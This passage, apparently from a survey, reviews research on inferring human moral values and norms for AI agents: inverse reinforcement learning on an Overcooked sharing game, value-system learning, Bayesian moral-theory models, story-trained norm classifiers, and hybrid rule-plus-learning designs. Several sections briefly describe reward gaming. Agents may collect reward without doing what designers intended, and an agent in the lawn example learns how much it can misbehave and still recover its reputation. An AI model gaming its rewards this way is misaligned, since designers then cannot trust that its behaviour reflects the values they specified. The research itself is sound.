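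Learning the biases from examples, as Shah and colleagues and Schwarzer and colleagues do, reduces the need to guess. But the examples need known rewards, or an assumption such as near-optimality in their place. For people, the obvious source is a game like Lunar Lander, in which the experimenter sets the goal. Such games provide evidence about how people plan and where they go wrong, but an observer who uses it to infer their values has to assume that they make the same errors when they pursue their own goals. A man who puts off a medical appointment may be afraid of what the doctor will tell him, and the way he plays Lunar Lander might never show how fear affects his choices.

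## Experiments that infer moral values from conduct

Experimenters can assign a volunteer a goal, such as landing a spacecraft on a pad, but not a level of concern for other people, so researchers who want to infer moral values must work with the values people already have. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) applied IRL to the conduct of 300 adults in the United States. They argue that no single moral code suits every culture, so a machine should learn the values of the community it works in by watching people, much as a child does.

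### A kitchen with a chance to help

The volunteers played a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. Each volunteer controlled a chef who had one minute to make onion soup by putting three onions in a pot, pouring the cooked soup into a bowl and delivering it. A delivered soup earned 10 points. A second chef, with a separate score, worked in an adjoining kitchen. In one kitchen the onions were much further from the stove. The chef in the convenient kitchen could leave an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, which saved the other chef a long walk but used up the helper's own time.

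The second chef was always a program, though the volunteers did not know this. They had the convenient kitchen in the first and third rounds, and the program called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second round they had the inconvenient kitchen, and a random draw determined whether the program passed them onions.

Of the volunteers, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latino people in the United States as more collectivist, so Oliveira and colleagues expected them to share more. In the first round, Latino volunteers shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for White volunteers (P < 0.001).

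The two groups still overlapped heavily. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, both larger than the averages. Nobody can share fewer than zero onions, so figures like these usually mean that many people shared little or nothing and a few shared a lot. The F statistic that Oliveira and colleagues report implies that group membership accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between individuals, so knowing a volunteer's group would have helped little in guessing how much she shared.

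Men shared more than women in the first round, and the researchers describe this effect as twice the size of the cultural one. Women made up 78 per cent of the White volunteers and 52 per cent of the Latino ones, so this imbalance probably explains part of the gap between the two groups. The researchers report that the cultural difference remained when they controlled for gender, age and politics. But they sorted the records for IRL by cultural group alone, so the rewards they inferred still reflect the different proportions of men and women.

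The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. By the third, volunteers whom the program had helped were sharing about twice as many onions per soup as they had at the start, while the others had hardly changed. Being helped for a minute may have made people care more about the other chef, or they may have always believed in returning favours and had none to return in the first round. A reward function inferred from the first round alone cannot distinguish these explanations, although they imply different behaviour towards someone who has been kind.

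### From shared onions to a weight on helping

Oliveira and colleagues used only the first round for IRL. They cut the record into short traces, each of which began when a volunteer picked up an onion and ended when she put it in her own pot or on the bridge. This gave 2,958 traces, of which 476 ended at the bridge. They fitted one reward function to the pooled traces of each group. For comparison, they fitted two more, one to the traces that ended in sharing and one to those that did not.

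The reward function was a small neural network that took in 18 numbers describing the situation and returned a single number. The inputs covered where the chef stood in relation to the onions, the bridge and the stove, which way she faced, whether she was on the shortest path to the stove with an onion, whether either chef held an onion, and whether there were onions in the pot or on the bridge. The researchers chose these features by hand and adjusted them based on training results. They then fitted the network using the maximum entropy method. They repeatedly trained a policy on the current reward, compared how often the policy and the volunteers visited each situation, and altered the network to reduce the difference.

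The groups were compared by their sharing ratio, which is the average reward along sharing traces divided by the average reward along cooking traces. The ratio was higher for the reward function fitted to Latino volunteers than for the one fitted to White volunteers, and both ratios lay between those of the two comparison cases. Both groups placed a high value on onions in their own pot. The Latino group's reward function gave more value than the White group's to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding an onion.

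They therefore recovered a group's average weight on helping in this game. That average may not describe any member. If one person in four passes an onion for every soup and the rest never pass any, the group averages 0.25 onions per soup, although nobody passes onions at that rate. Pooling also gives busy players more influence, because someone who handles fifteen onions contributes three times as many traces as someone who handles five. Whether a machine should treat a person according to such an average is a separate, ethical question.

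The comparison between groups also depends on an assumption about how carefully people play. Suppose we simplify each trace to a single Boltzmann choice between cooking and sharing, and let Δ be the extra value of cooking. Taking both groups together,

βΔ = ln(2,482 / 476) ≈ 1.65

and volunteers share 16 per cent of the time. A group with the same values that played half as carefully would have a product of 0.83 and share 30 per cent of the time. An observer who assumed the same β for both, as maximum entropy IRL in effect does, would conclude that the careless group cared more about others. As with the wallets, more traces would not correct the mistake.

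The 18 features also do not cover every reason for passing an onion, and none of them records the call for help. If a volunteer shared because she was embarrassed to ignore a request, the inferred value of an onion on the bridge would still rise, and her reward function would look the same as that of someone who wanted the other chef to do well. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only behaviour and did not ask what people believed or intended. This matters all the more because the partner was a program, and a volunteer who guessed this might have kept every onion without being indifferent to people.

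### New kitchens and a different task

The researchers next tried the rewards in six new kitchens, without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of these, more in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino reward function produced the higher sharing ratio in all six, which shows that the order of the two rewards holds when the floor plan changes. No volunteers played in the new kitchens, so it is unknown whether the rewards predict what people from either group would do there.

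A second test moved from onions to money. A simulated agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer neighbour with 2. Each has to pay 1 or 2 units at every step, and both receive a salary from time to time, though the neighbour's is too small to live on. At each step the agent either keeps its money or donates one unit. It earns 1 whenever it has money, loses 1 when its balance falls to zero, and also earns a certain amount, w, whenever the neighbour has money. Oliveira and colleagues took w from the kitchen game:

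| Reward function fitted to | w |
|---|---|
| Cooking traces only | 0 |
| White volunteers | 0.08 |
| Latino volunteers | 0.27 |
| Sharing traces only | 1 |

The agent with w = 0.27 donated more often than the agent with w = 0.08, and the order stayed the same when the researchers varied the length of the task and the expenses. The weights make this unsurprising. Being penniless for one step lowers the donor's reward by 2, counting the lost reward and the penalty. If donating one unit keeps the neighbour solvent for one more step but has a probability p of leaving the donor penniless for one step, donating is worthwhile when 2p is less than w. The agent with the White weight (0.08) will therefore accept a risk of up to 4 per cent, and the agent with the Latino weight (0.27) a risk of up to 13.5 per cent. Without the penalty, the limits would be 8 and 27 per cent. So the inferred weights determine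 which agent gives more, but how much each gives depends partly on the penalty, which the researchers set by hand and did not infer from the volunteers.

The researchers also translated the features by hand. They treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource". They could instead have treated the value of an onion on the bridge as the value of giving. An agent with that reward would donate to a rich neighbour as readily as to a poor one. The two translations fit the kitchen records equally well because the records contain no money.

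Another reason to doubt the chosen translation is that each trace ended when the volunteer put her onion down, normally before the other chef would have picked up a shared onion. It is therefore unclear how much the weight on the other chef holding an onion reflects a wish for that chef to have one.

The size of the weights is just as hard to assess. Latino volunteers shared 1.7 times as many onions per soup as White volunteers, and their weight came out 3.4 times as large. There is no record of the true weights, so a reward function can only be checked by whether it reproduces the behaviour it was inferred from and whether it predicts behaviour elsewhere. Oliveira and colleagues propose having Latino and White volunteers play the donation game, and say that a mismatch would mean the machine was culturally misaligned. They also mention a study by Cronk that used the Trust Game, an economic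 game about sending money to a partner. Maasai men played it differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, so a single game may be a poor sample of what a group values.

The researchers also acknowledge that their test was narrow, covering two groups and one kind of helping in a game with one obvious way to be kind. Little was at stake, because volunteers on the main recruitment platform received a flat two dollars and nobody earned more by delivering more soup. The researchers suspect that the difference between the groups might change if sharing cost real money. They warn that a machine that learns from a community may pick up the community's prejudices as well as its generosity, and suggest filtering what the machine learns and does. Such filters would have to rely on a standard other than the community's observed behaviour.

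### Values with names

Oliveira and colleagues described the kitchen first and then looked for a value in the weights. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with named values, such as efficiency and sustainability, that somebody has already identified as relevant. They first learn what counts as serving each value, which they call its grounding, and then infer how much weight a particular agent gives each one, which they call the agent's value system.

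In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a longer one by motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the routes at

city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6
motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

and takes the motorway. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that she cares more about sustainability. To infer her weights correctly, an observer needs to know how far apart the routes are on each value.

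For this reason, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not learn the grounding from behaviour. They assume that experts can compare pairs of routes on one value at a time and report how much better one is than the other:

y = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(A′))

where A and A′ are the scores of the two routes. For the city route against the motorway, y is 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. A neural network then learns scores that reproduce these comparisons. The researchers prove that, if the network can represent the true scores and a chain of comparisons links all the routes, the scores it learns for those routes differ from the true ones only by a constant. Knowing the order alone would not be enough. A network could double every efficiency score without contradicting any expert, and the driver's weight on efficiency would then appear to be half what it was.

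Once the grounding is in place, maximum entropy IRL adjusts the weights until the resulting policy visits the same situations as the agent. The researchers tested the method on simulated agents whose weights they had chosen. In one test, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many people as possible, even at great risk). In the other, drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency cross a network of 714 road segments modelled on part of Shanghai.

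For the firefighters, the method recovered the weights almost exactly, inferring 0.401 for professionalism and 0.601 for proximity when the agent's true weights were 0.4 and 0.6. The inferred value systems also ranked more than 99 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of action sequences correctly.

With the drivers, the inferred policies reproduced the routes exactly, but some of the weights were wrong:

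| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights of one driver | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Inferred weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

This driver does not care about sustainability, but the method gave sustainability about 15 per cent of the total weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fuel use and travel time rise and fall together on these roads, so different weights can produce the same routes. The drivers also always took their best route, which probably made their values harder to infer. The firefighters sometimes chose a worse action, and such lapses help an observer who knows how people err.

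The wrong weights still ranked 95 per cent of random pairs of routes correctly, so the error does little harm while fuel and time stay linked. Suppose a new road breaks that link by saving 4 units of fuel but taking 1 unit of time longer, with equal comfort. The driver would lose 0.67 by using it, but a machine with the inferred weights would calculate a gain of 4 × 0.148 − 0.447 ≈ 0.15 and send her down it. This is another case of the reward transfer problem, and here the inferred preference, which the driver does not have, also carries the moral label "sustainability".

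These results also come from nearly ideal conditions. The researchers generated the expert comparisons from the true scores and gave the IRL method each agent's complete policy instead of a sample of its behaviour. They assumed that agents choose by their values and consider anything else only to break a tie. A real driver may speed because she is late for a funeral, and the method would count this as a concern for efficiency. They also assumed that everyone means the same thing by each value, though they note that "fairness" can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of work to another. They say it is unclear how far the results would extend to real data.

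### A learner that begins with moral principles

Children manage a harder version of this task. They see a few adults help some people and not others, and come to expect how those adults would treat people they have never met. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, proposed a model from cognitive science of how they might do it. The learner assumes that each person i gains or loses from other people's welfare as well as her own:

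U = w_self × R(i) + (1 − w_self) × Σ v(i, j) R(j), summing over everyone else

R(j) is the welfare of person j, and v(i, j) is how much i values j. The model derives these values from a few relationships:

v(i, j) = b(i, j) + Σ w_p f_p(i, j), summing over principles p

Here f_p is 1 if i and j have a given relationship and 0 otherwise, and w_p is the weight i gives that relationship. The term b is any personal bond, such as love or hatred, that the principles do not explain. Besides the self, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues include five relationships that can carry moral weight: being kin, belonging to the same group, simply being people, having a record of mutual help, and belonging to a wider community of cooperators.

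Suppose a woman gives weights of 0.5 to herself, 0.3 to kin, 0.15 to her group and 0.05 to all people. She can give up 10 units of welfare to provide someone else with 30. If that person is her sister, the last three weights all apply, so v is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5 and helping is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 2.5. For a stranger from another group, only the last weight applies, so v is 0.05 and helping is worth −4.25. An observer who knows the relationships can therefore learn about her principles from whom she helps and how much welfare she gives up to do so.

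The learner infers the weights by Bayes' theorem, assuming that people choose by the Boltzmann rule. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues state the prior in three parts. The first concerns the weights W of each person i:

W(i) ~ Normal(W_group, S_group)

Each person's weights scatter around the average of her group, with a spread S, and the model then makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1. The learner does not know the group averages beforehand and infers them along with the individual weights. The second part concerns links of mutual help, which the learner cannot see directly:

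P(links) = Π λ exp(−λ f(i, j)), multiplying over all pairs of people

Every additional link makes a pattern less probable, and the penalty grows with λ. The third part concerns the community of cooperators. If each of n people belongs to it with probability q, then a community with m particular members has probability

P(community) = qᵐ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

The group average lets the learner make a reasonable guess about someone it has barely observed. Suppose a group gives kin an average weight of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a few acts suggest that one member's weight is 0.6, with a standard error of 0.2. Ignoring the rescaling, the learner estimates that member's weight at 0.36. If many more acts reduce the standard error to 0.02, the estimate rises to 0.59. This part of the prior strongly influences the estimate at first, but its influence fades as evidence accumulates, unlike that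 of the prior on β in the wallet example.

The researchers tested the model on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. Recording a separate value for how each agent treats every other would take 380 numbers, but the model uses six weights per agent, or 120 in total. After observing 500 to 2,000 distinct decisions, the learner had a good estimate of the weights of its relatives and its own group. It was much less certain about the other group, whose members it rarely saw act. It identified the community of cooperators quickly but found individual links of mutual help more slowly and with more mistakes.

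All of this was simulation, and the learner had the right choice rule, the right list of principles and full knowledge of who was related to whom. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the particular priors provisional. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up on self-driving cars, draws on the same kind of model to learn from human moral judgements. These judgements are opinions about what should happen, which people do not always act on.

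The 2017 paper describes a case in which conduct would mislead the learner. Someone is kind to a few members of another group. She may care little about group boundaries, or she may care a great deal about them and happen to have some friends in the other group. When the evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, the inference depends on the prior. A high λ makes special friendships improbable under the prior, so the learner is more likely to attribute her kindness to general goodwill. The problem would be worse if the learner also had to infer the personal bonds b, because any weights could then fit her conduct if the bonds were adjusted to match. The inference formula avoids this by leaving the bonds out of the unknowns.

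Knowing what other people value does not determine what the learner should value. In the model, a child moves its own weights towards those of the people it cares about, starting with a caregiver, and also adjusts those weights to match its feelings for particular individuals. When a quarter of the simulated agents in each generation formed an attachment to a randomly chosen agent, mostly partial values gave way to mostly impartial ones within three generations. When they formed attachments to the agents they met most often, the change took about ten generations. A machine built this way would need somebody to choose its first attachments, and the values it inferred from one generation might be out of date in the next.

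### What the conduct was free to decide

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues observe that a designer has to choose how much moral structure to build into a machine. A machine with too little learns slowly and cannot generalise to new people, while one with too much cannot represent the values people actually have. All three projects built in a lot of structure, but their choices allow an observer to discover different things.

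Some of these experiments could not have detected spite. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allow only weights of zero or more, so a driver who enjoyed wasting fuel would at worst seem indifferent to sustainability. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also give their principles only positive weights, and the decisions their learner observes offer no chance to hurt anyone. The neural network in the kitchen study could have assigned a negative value to the other chef's holding an onion, so the volunteers' behaviour helped to determine that the value was positive. But the network could not have found a concern for honesty or for the planet, because none of its features related to either.

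If a volunteer passes an onion to a stranger who has asked for it, each framework would treat the act as evidence for a different value. With the kitchen features, the act raises the estimated value of an onion on the bridge. Under the method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, someone would first have to list a value such as kindness and have experts judge how well passing onions serves it. The act would then raise the volunteer's estimated weight on kindness. The kind of learner Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe would attribute the act to regard for all people and, if the stranger might belong to her group, partly to loyalty to that group. If she only wanted the exclamation mark to go away, all three would still attribute some concern for others to her, and observing her pass many more onions in the same kitchen would strengthen that inference.

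## Agents trained with a model of social norms

Some researchers have tried to take a prior from stories and written rules and give it to an agent before it starts work, because these sources state a community's standards openly. In the children's comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*, for example, whatever Gallant does is right and whatever Goofus does is wrong. Behaviour alone is harder to interpret, since an observer who sees a volunteer pass an onion to another chef has to guess why she did it. Most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and took place in small artificial worlds.

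### A classifier trained on a comic strip

In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) built the norm classifier that Al Nahian and colleagues later gave to their agents. They fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLNet, on sentences about what Goofus and Gallant do. They proposed the classifier as a complement to inferring values from behaviour.

Al Nahian and colleagues report that the model of social norms was up to 90 per cent accurate on the comic strip it was trained on, and 83 and 85 per cent accurate on two other collections of text without further training. Their agents also used the model in new settings without further training. If it was about as accurate there as on the two other collections, about one in six of its verdicts would have been wrong.

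### Turning verdicts into behaviour

The classifier scores sentences rather than actions, so its scores have to be linked to the agent's choices. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that the two rewards are hard to balance if the score is simply added to the task reward, because the agent may pursue one and ignore the other, or settle on a compromise that achieves neither. They tried multiplying the task reward by the score instead, as well as policy shaping, which leaves the reward unchanged and re-ranks the agent's actions at each step.

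*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), which borrows the re-ranking step, traces policy shaping to work by Griffith and colleagues in 2013. In early versions, people gave the agent advice on its actions. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 volunteers criticise an agent's moves in a version of Pac-Man. The agent did better with their advice than with advice from a program based on one winning strategy, perhaps because the volunteers did not discourage it from exploring other ways to win. Al Nahian and colleagues replaced the human teachers with the classifier.

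Let m(a) be the classifier's "acceptable" score for action a minus its "unacceptable" score. Policy shaping then computes

new score of a = old score of a × m(a)

and the agent chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, using these scores in place of Q. Suppose a post-office agent scores stamping a form at 3 and helping a customer at 2, so that it stamps the form 73 per cent of the time. If m is 1 for stamping and 2 for helping, the new scores are 3 and 4, and the agent helps the customer 73 per cent of the time. The rule as written has a flaw, because the old scores can be negative. An action with a score of −2 and an m of −1 ends up with a score of +2, although both the agent and the classifier counted against it.

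### Three text worlds

Al Nahian and colleagues tested these methods in three text games, where an agent reads a list of available actions and picks one. To keep their own wording from influencing the classifier's output, they asked 50 people online to describe the actions, and kept three descriptions of each. Whenever the agent took an action, the game randomly chose one of its three descriptions to pass to the classifier.

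In the playground world, the agent has to put on its sports gear and join a team meeting before a game. It can also help or annoy its teammates, which doesn't affect the task. In the superhero world, it has to stop a bank robbery. The short route involves beating an informant and shooting the robber, and the longer one involves doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender. In the clerk world, the agent stamps forms at a post office, and each time it helps someone, one randomly chosen form no longer earns a reward.

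| World | Task reward only | Reward multiplied by the classifier's score | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Full marks for the task; learns that other actions are unnecessary | Full marks; in one version, about 40 per cent of actions are "normative" | Full marks; about 40 per cent of actions are "normative" |
| Superhero | Full marks; prefers the violent route | Full marks; almost always takes the peaceful route | Full marks; usually takes the peaceful route |
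| Clerk | The highest task reward; almost never helps | Almost never helps | About 40 per cent of the best task reward; helps much more often |

The formulas explain part of this pattern. In the superhero world, both routes lead to acts that earn a task reward, so multiplying by the classifier's score can make the peaceful route worth more. In the clerk world, helping a customer earns no task reward, so multiplying by the score still gives zero and the agent has no incentive to help. Policy shaping does not depend on the reward for the act, and it did change the agent's behaviour in the clerk world. Late in training, however, the shaped agent's task reward fell without any increase in how much it helped.

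The researchers describe their agents' behaviour as "perceived as being more normative", but nobody outside the team rated it, and they counted actions by their own labels. In the playground and clerk worlds, they labelled an action "normative" if the shortest solution did not need it and it did not make the agent fail. Taken literally, that definition includes annoying one's teammates, so the 40 per cent in the playground world shows that the agent did more than its task required, but not that it was kind. The superhero result is better evidence because it compares peaceful acts with violent ones.

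The classifier's verdicts on individual actions also give reason for caution. These are its average scores for some of the 36 actions in the three worlds:

| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| Avoid the meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 | 0.148 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | 0.127 |
| Join the meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
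| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | 0.035 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

Walking south scores worse than beating an informant, and avoiding the team meeting scores better than joining it. Every agent still learned to attend because the task rewarded joining, which hides this fault in the scores. In a job where only the classifier gave an agent a reason to behave well, the agent could score perfectly on it and still behave badly.

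The wording of the descriptions also affected what the agents learned. The researchers trained a separate agent on each of the three sets of descriptions in the superhero world. Two learned to prefer the peaceful acts, but the third learned a mixture of peaceful and violent ones because the classifier had misjudged some of the sentences. Strangers wrote the descriptions, and the agents could not alter them. An agent that described its own actions might learn to improve the description instead of the action, but the researchers did not test this.

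To avoid the comic strip's Western norms, someone could train a classifier on other texts, though Al Nahian and colleagues note that few suitable collections exist. They also warn that anyone could make the agent antisocial by reversing the sign of the classifier's output. As with the reversed planner and reward, the two agents differ only by a minus sign, but here the labels on the training sentences show which one is antisocial.

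### Demonstrators who disagree

A comic strip with one good boy and one bad boy leaves no room for disagreement about norms. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, went back to learning norms from demonstrations, but allowed the demonstrators to have different priorities. Their method infers a separate reward function from each demonstrator by a form of maximum entropy IRL. It then has to find out how much weight each reward function should get, so it shows a judge two of the agent's own attempts at the task and asks which is better. It assumes that the judge answers by a Boltzmann rule:

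P(judge prefers attempt 1) = exp(w·r₁) / (exp(w·r₁) + exp(w·r₂))

Here w·r₁ is the first attempt's total weighted reward. At the start, all non-negative weights up to a fixed overall size are equally probable. Each answer updates the probabilities by Bayes' theorem, and the agent trains on the average weights until the next question. The method picks pairs of attempts for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.

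In the emergency task, six people are lost on a 6-by-6 grid and the agent has 75 steps. It earns a reward for time spent at a fire extinguisher and none for rescuing anyone. The method learned the value of rescue from 50 demonstrations by a program that saved as many people as it could. A simulated judge then compared pairs of attempts, preferring the one that saved more people and breaking ties by time at the extinguisher. After 25 of these comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. An agent that learned its whole reward from comparisons, with no demonstrations and no task reward, saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher, even after 1,000 comparisons.

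The extra questions were meant to make up for the missing information, so this test does not compare two ways of using the same evidence. It does show how much a few comparisons can achieve when the learner already has a reward function for each aim and only needs to learn how to balance them.

The delivery task uses a 16-by-16 grid with twelve parcels to deliver, twelve people who need help, twelve dirty tiles and eight vases that break if the agent steps on them. One demonstrator helped people, the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. The judge asked for various ratios of delivering, helping and cleaning, and after 25 questions most of the agents came close to the requested ratio. The agents often avoided the vases even though the judge never mentioned them. They broke more vases when the judge gave more weight to delivery, because the researchers had written the delivery reward by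 hand and it did not account for vases.

Peschl and colleagues then dropped the delivery reward and had the judge always prefer whichever attempt broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer. If breaking a vase earns −1 under one demonstrator's reward function and −2 under the other's, every mixture with positive weights penalizes it, whatever the judge answers. This result directly supports the claim about stability, because a norm learned beforehand persisted despite feedback designed to overturn it.

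The same mechanism would protect a fault both demonstrators shared. If neither had cared about people who needed help, the judge could not have taught the agent to help them by preferring attempts that helped more. Peschl and colleagues say that the protection holds only when every learned reward function leads to safe behaviour, and somebody has to check this before relying on the protection.

Every demonstrator and judge was a program. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the judge's answers with random ones, the agent's priorities moved noticeably away from the requested ones. Real people would probably be less consistent than the original judge. The learned reward functions also worked less well when the researchers used them to train an agent from scratch. They suspect the functions had become tied to the situations the original learner visited, which would limit their use elsewhere.

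### Rules that depend on the past

Suppose a nurse may give an injection at noon only if the patient agreed when last asked. At nine o'clock one patient agreed and another refused, and both have been asleep since. If the state describes only the room at noon, the two cases are the same state. Any reward function defined on states and actions must give the injection the same value in both, so it cannot express the rule.

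In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue on these grounds that a machine should infer explicit norms instead of rewards. They write norms in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually", "at the next step" and "until" to ordinary logic. In their example, whenever a patient consents, a care robot must give care at every step until she withdraws her consent, and whenever she withdraws it, the robot must give none until she consents again.

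In their simulation, the patient gives or withdraws consent at random, each with a probability of 0.1 per step. The state records only whether the robot has just given care and whether the patient is signalling now. A program that obeyed the norm provided 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and the researchers used a standard IRL algorithm to infer a reward for each of the six possible states. In 500 trials, the robot that followed the inferred rewards took the wrong action on 30 to 70 per cent of steps.

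This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it follows from how the researchers set up the rewards. What happens next depends only on the robot's action and on chance, so when rewards are attached to states, the same action is best at every step. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time. Rewarding actions would have worked better. Since the state includes the robot's last action, one could reward the robot for repeating that action until the patient signals. It would then behave perfectly after her first signal, though if it did make a mistake, it would repeat it until the next signal. The injection has no such shortcut, because nothing in the room at noon shows what the patient said at nine.

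Defenders of IRL can reply that an ordinary reward function is enough if the designer adds the patient's last answer to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this but say that a designer who knows which past events matter practically knows the norm already. Storing the whole past would not help, because no situation would ever occur twice. A norm in temporal logic can be converted into a small machine that stores exactly what the norm requires, such as whether the last answer was yes. But the learner still needs terms like "consent given" from which to build norms, and Kasenberg and colleagues concede that somebody may have to supply these, much as IRL needs to be given features.

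Their program infers a norm by searching for short formulas that the demonstrator violates much less than an agent acting at random would. It measures a violation by the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted from the record for the rest to comply, with later steps counting for less. The comparison with random behaviour excludes empty norms such as "do anything at all", which every record satisfies, including a random agent's.

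Kasenberg and colleagues tested the program on agents that pursued rewards and had no norms. They placed a random reward in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid and inferred norms from the behaviour of an optimal agent. In many of the 50 trials, a robot that obeyed the inferred norm earned nearly as much as the optimal agent. A rule such as "always be in this cell" can thus reproduce much of what a reward-seeker does. They did not show that the program could find the consent norm from behaviour. They write that it could in principle, but that the search would take a long time and that inferring such formulas efficiently remained an open problem.

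People also hold norms that conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, assume that the observer already knows a person's norms and wants to learn how much each one matters. Their algorithm searches for weights that make the observed behaviour as close as possible to that of a nearly optimal norm-follower. They tried it on a 3-by-3 grid with one cell to seek and one to avoid. How much a violation counts again depends on how long it lasts, so an hour of loud music would count for far more than a single punch. They doubt that real moral norms work this way and say that other measures could replace duration.

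### Combining rules with learning

In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) arrange methods of this kind on a scale from fixed rules to pure learning, with IRL and RLHF at the learning end. Rules are easy to inspect, but they miss situations nobody foresaw and may contradict one another. Learned values adapt better but carry no guarantee, and an agent may find ways to collect reward without doing what its designers intended. The researchers favour the middle of the scale, where a designer states a moral principle as a reward and the agent learns from experience how to act on it.

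One such principle is to maximise everyone's total payoff. In one game, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, two who cheat get 1 each, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Against a cooperator, a selfish agent cheats to get 5 points instead of 3, while an agent rewarded for the total cooperates because that makes the total 6 instead of 5. But the agent rewarded for the total also cooperates with someone who always cheats, because the total is then 5 instead of 2. Anyone can spot this flaw by looking at the reward before training begins, which is much harder with a classifier or a learned reward model.

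More recent designs combine several sources of norms in one agent. Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, separate mandatory rules, such as traffic law, from social customs that a program learns from records of human behaviour. The agent cannot break a rule, because the system replaces any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. It can break a custom, but this damages its reputation, a number w between 0 and 1 that multiplies whatever it earns. After each step,

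new w = the smaller of w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001 and δ

where δ is 1 if the agent has just complied fully and falls towards 0 the further it strays. The designer sets α, which determines how quickly the agent regains its reputation.

The simplest test is a grid with a lawn, where the custom is to keep off the grass. Reaching the goal adds 100 points and each step subtracts 1, or up to 2 for an agent in disgrace. The table shows the discounted total for three routes.

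| α | Worst offence against the lawn | Lesser offence | Keeps off the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.2 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

With α = 10, an agent that has lost its whole reputation recovers it in four good steps. Its best plan is to cross the lawn early and then behave well, so that its reputation is fully restored by the time it reaches the goal. With α = 5, the agent would arrive with a reputation of 0.26 and collect only about a quarter of the prize. The agent is therefore learning how much it can misbehave and still collect the prize, which depends on the value of α that the designer chose.

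Varys and colleagues point out that the lawful route has the same value at every setting of α, so a designer can lower α until that route has the highest value. This is easy when the designer knows which route is right. For harder problems, they propose a statistical test under which an agent is aligned if its behaviour cannot be distinguished from the human records wherever customs and rules are compatible. Many agents would pass a short enough trial, and an agent that truly passes has learned the community's legal customs, bad as well as good. They report that in their experiments, which also include simulated traffic, agents with only the rules behaved unsocially, while agents with only the learned customs might break the law because they could not distinguish serious norms from minor ones.

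In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) present theory and algorithms for designing an environment in which an agent that pursues its own objective is guaranteed to learn behaviour aligned with several moral values. This guarantee is relative to the values the designer starts with.

For agents built on language models, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, propose combining an explicit moral reward with a reward model learned from people's preferences. The explicit reward would be open to inspection and take few resources to apply, while the learned one would adapt to individual users. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment. The hard cases are those in which a user's preferences conflict with the principle behind the explicit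 reward. Simply adding the two rewards would let a strong enough preference outweigh the principle. If the principle always takes priority, as the mandatory rules do in the design of Varys and colleagues, users cannot correct it when it is wrong.

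## Arguments about whose values count and whether values are rewards

A designer choosing between a user's preferences and a moral principle needs to know how much authority preferences deserve. Several philosophers and computer scientists think preferences deserve less than IRL researchers usually assume. Some of their objections apply only to simple reward functions or to a particular prior, so researchers could answer them with a better model. Others would still apply even if an observer knew exactly what everybody wanted.

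### Preferences and the reasons behind them

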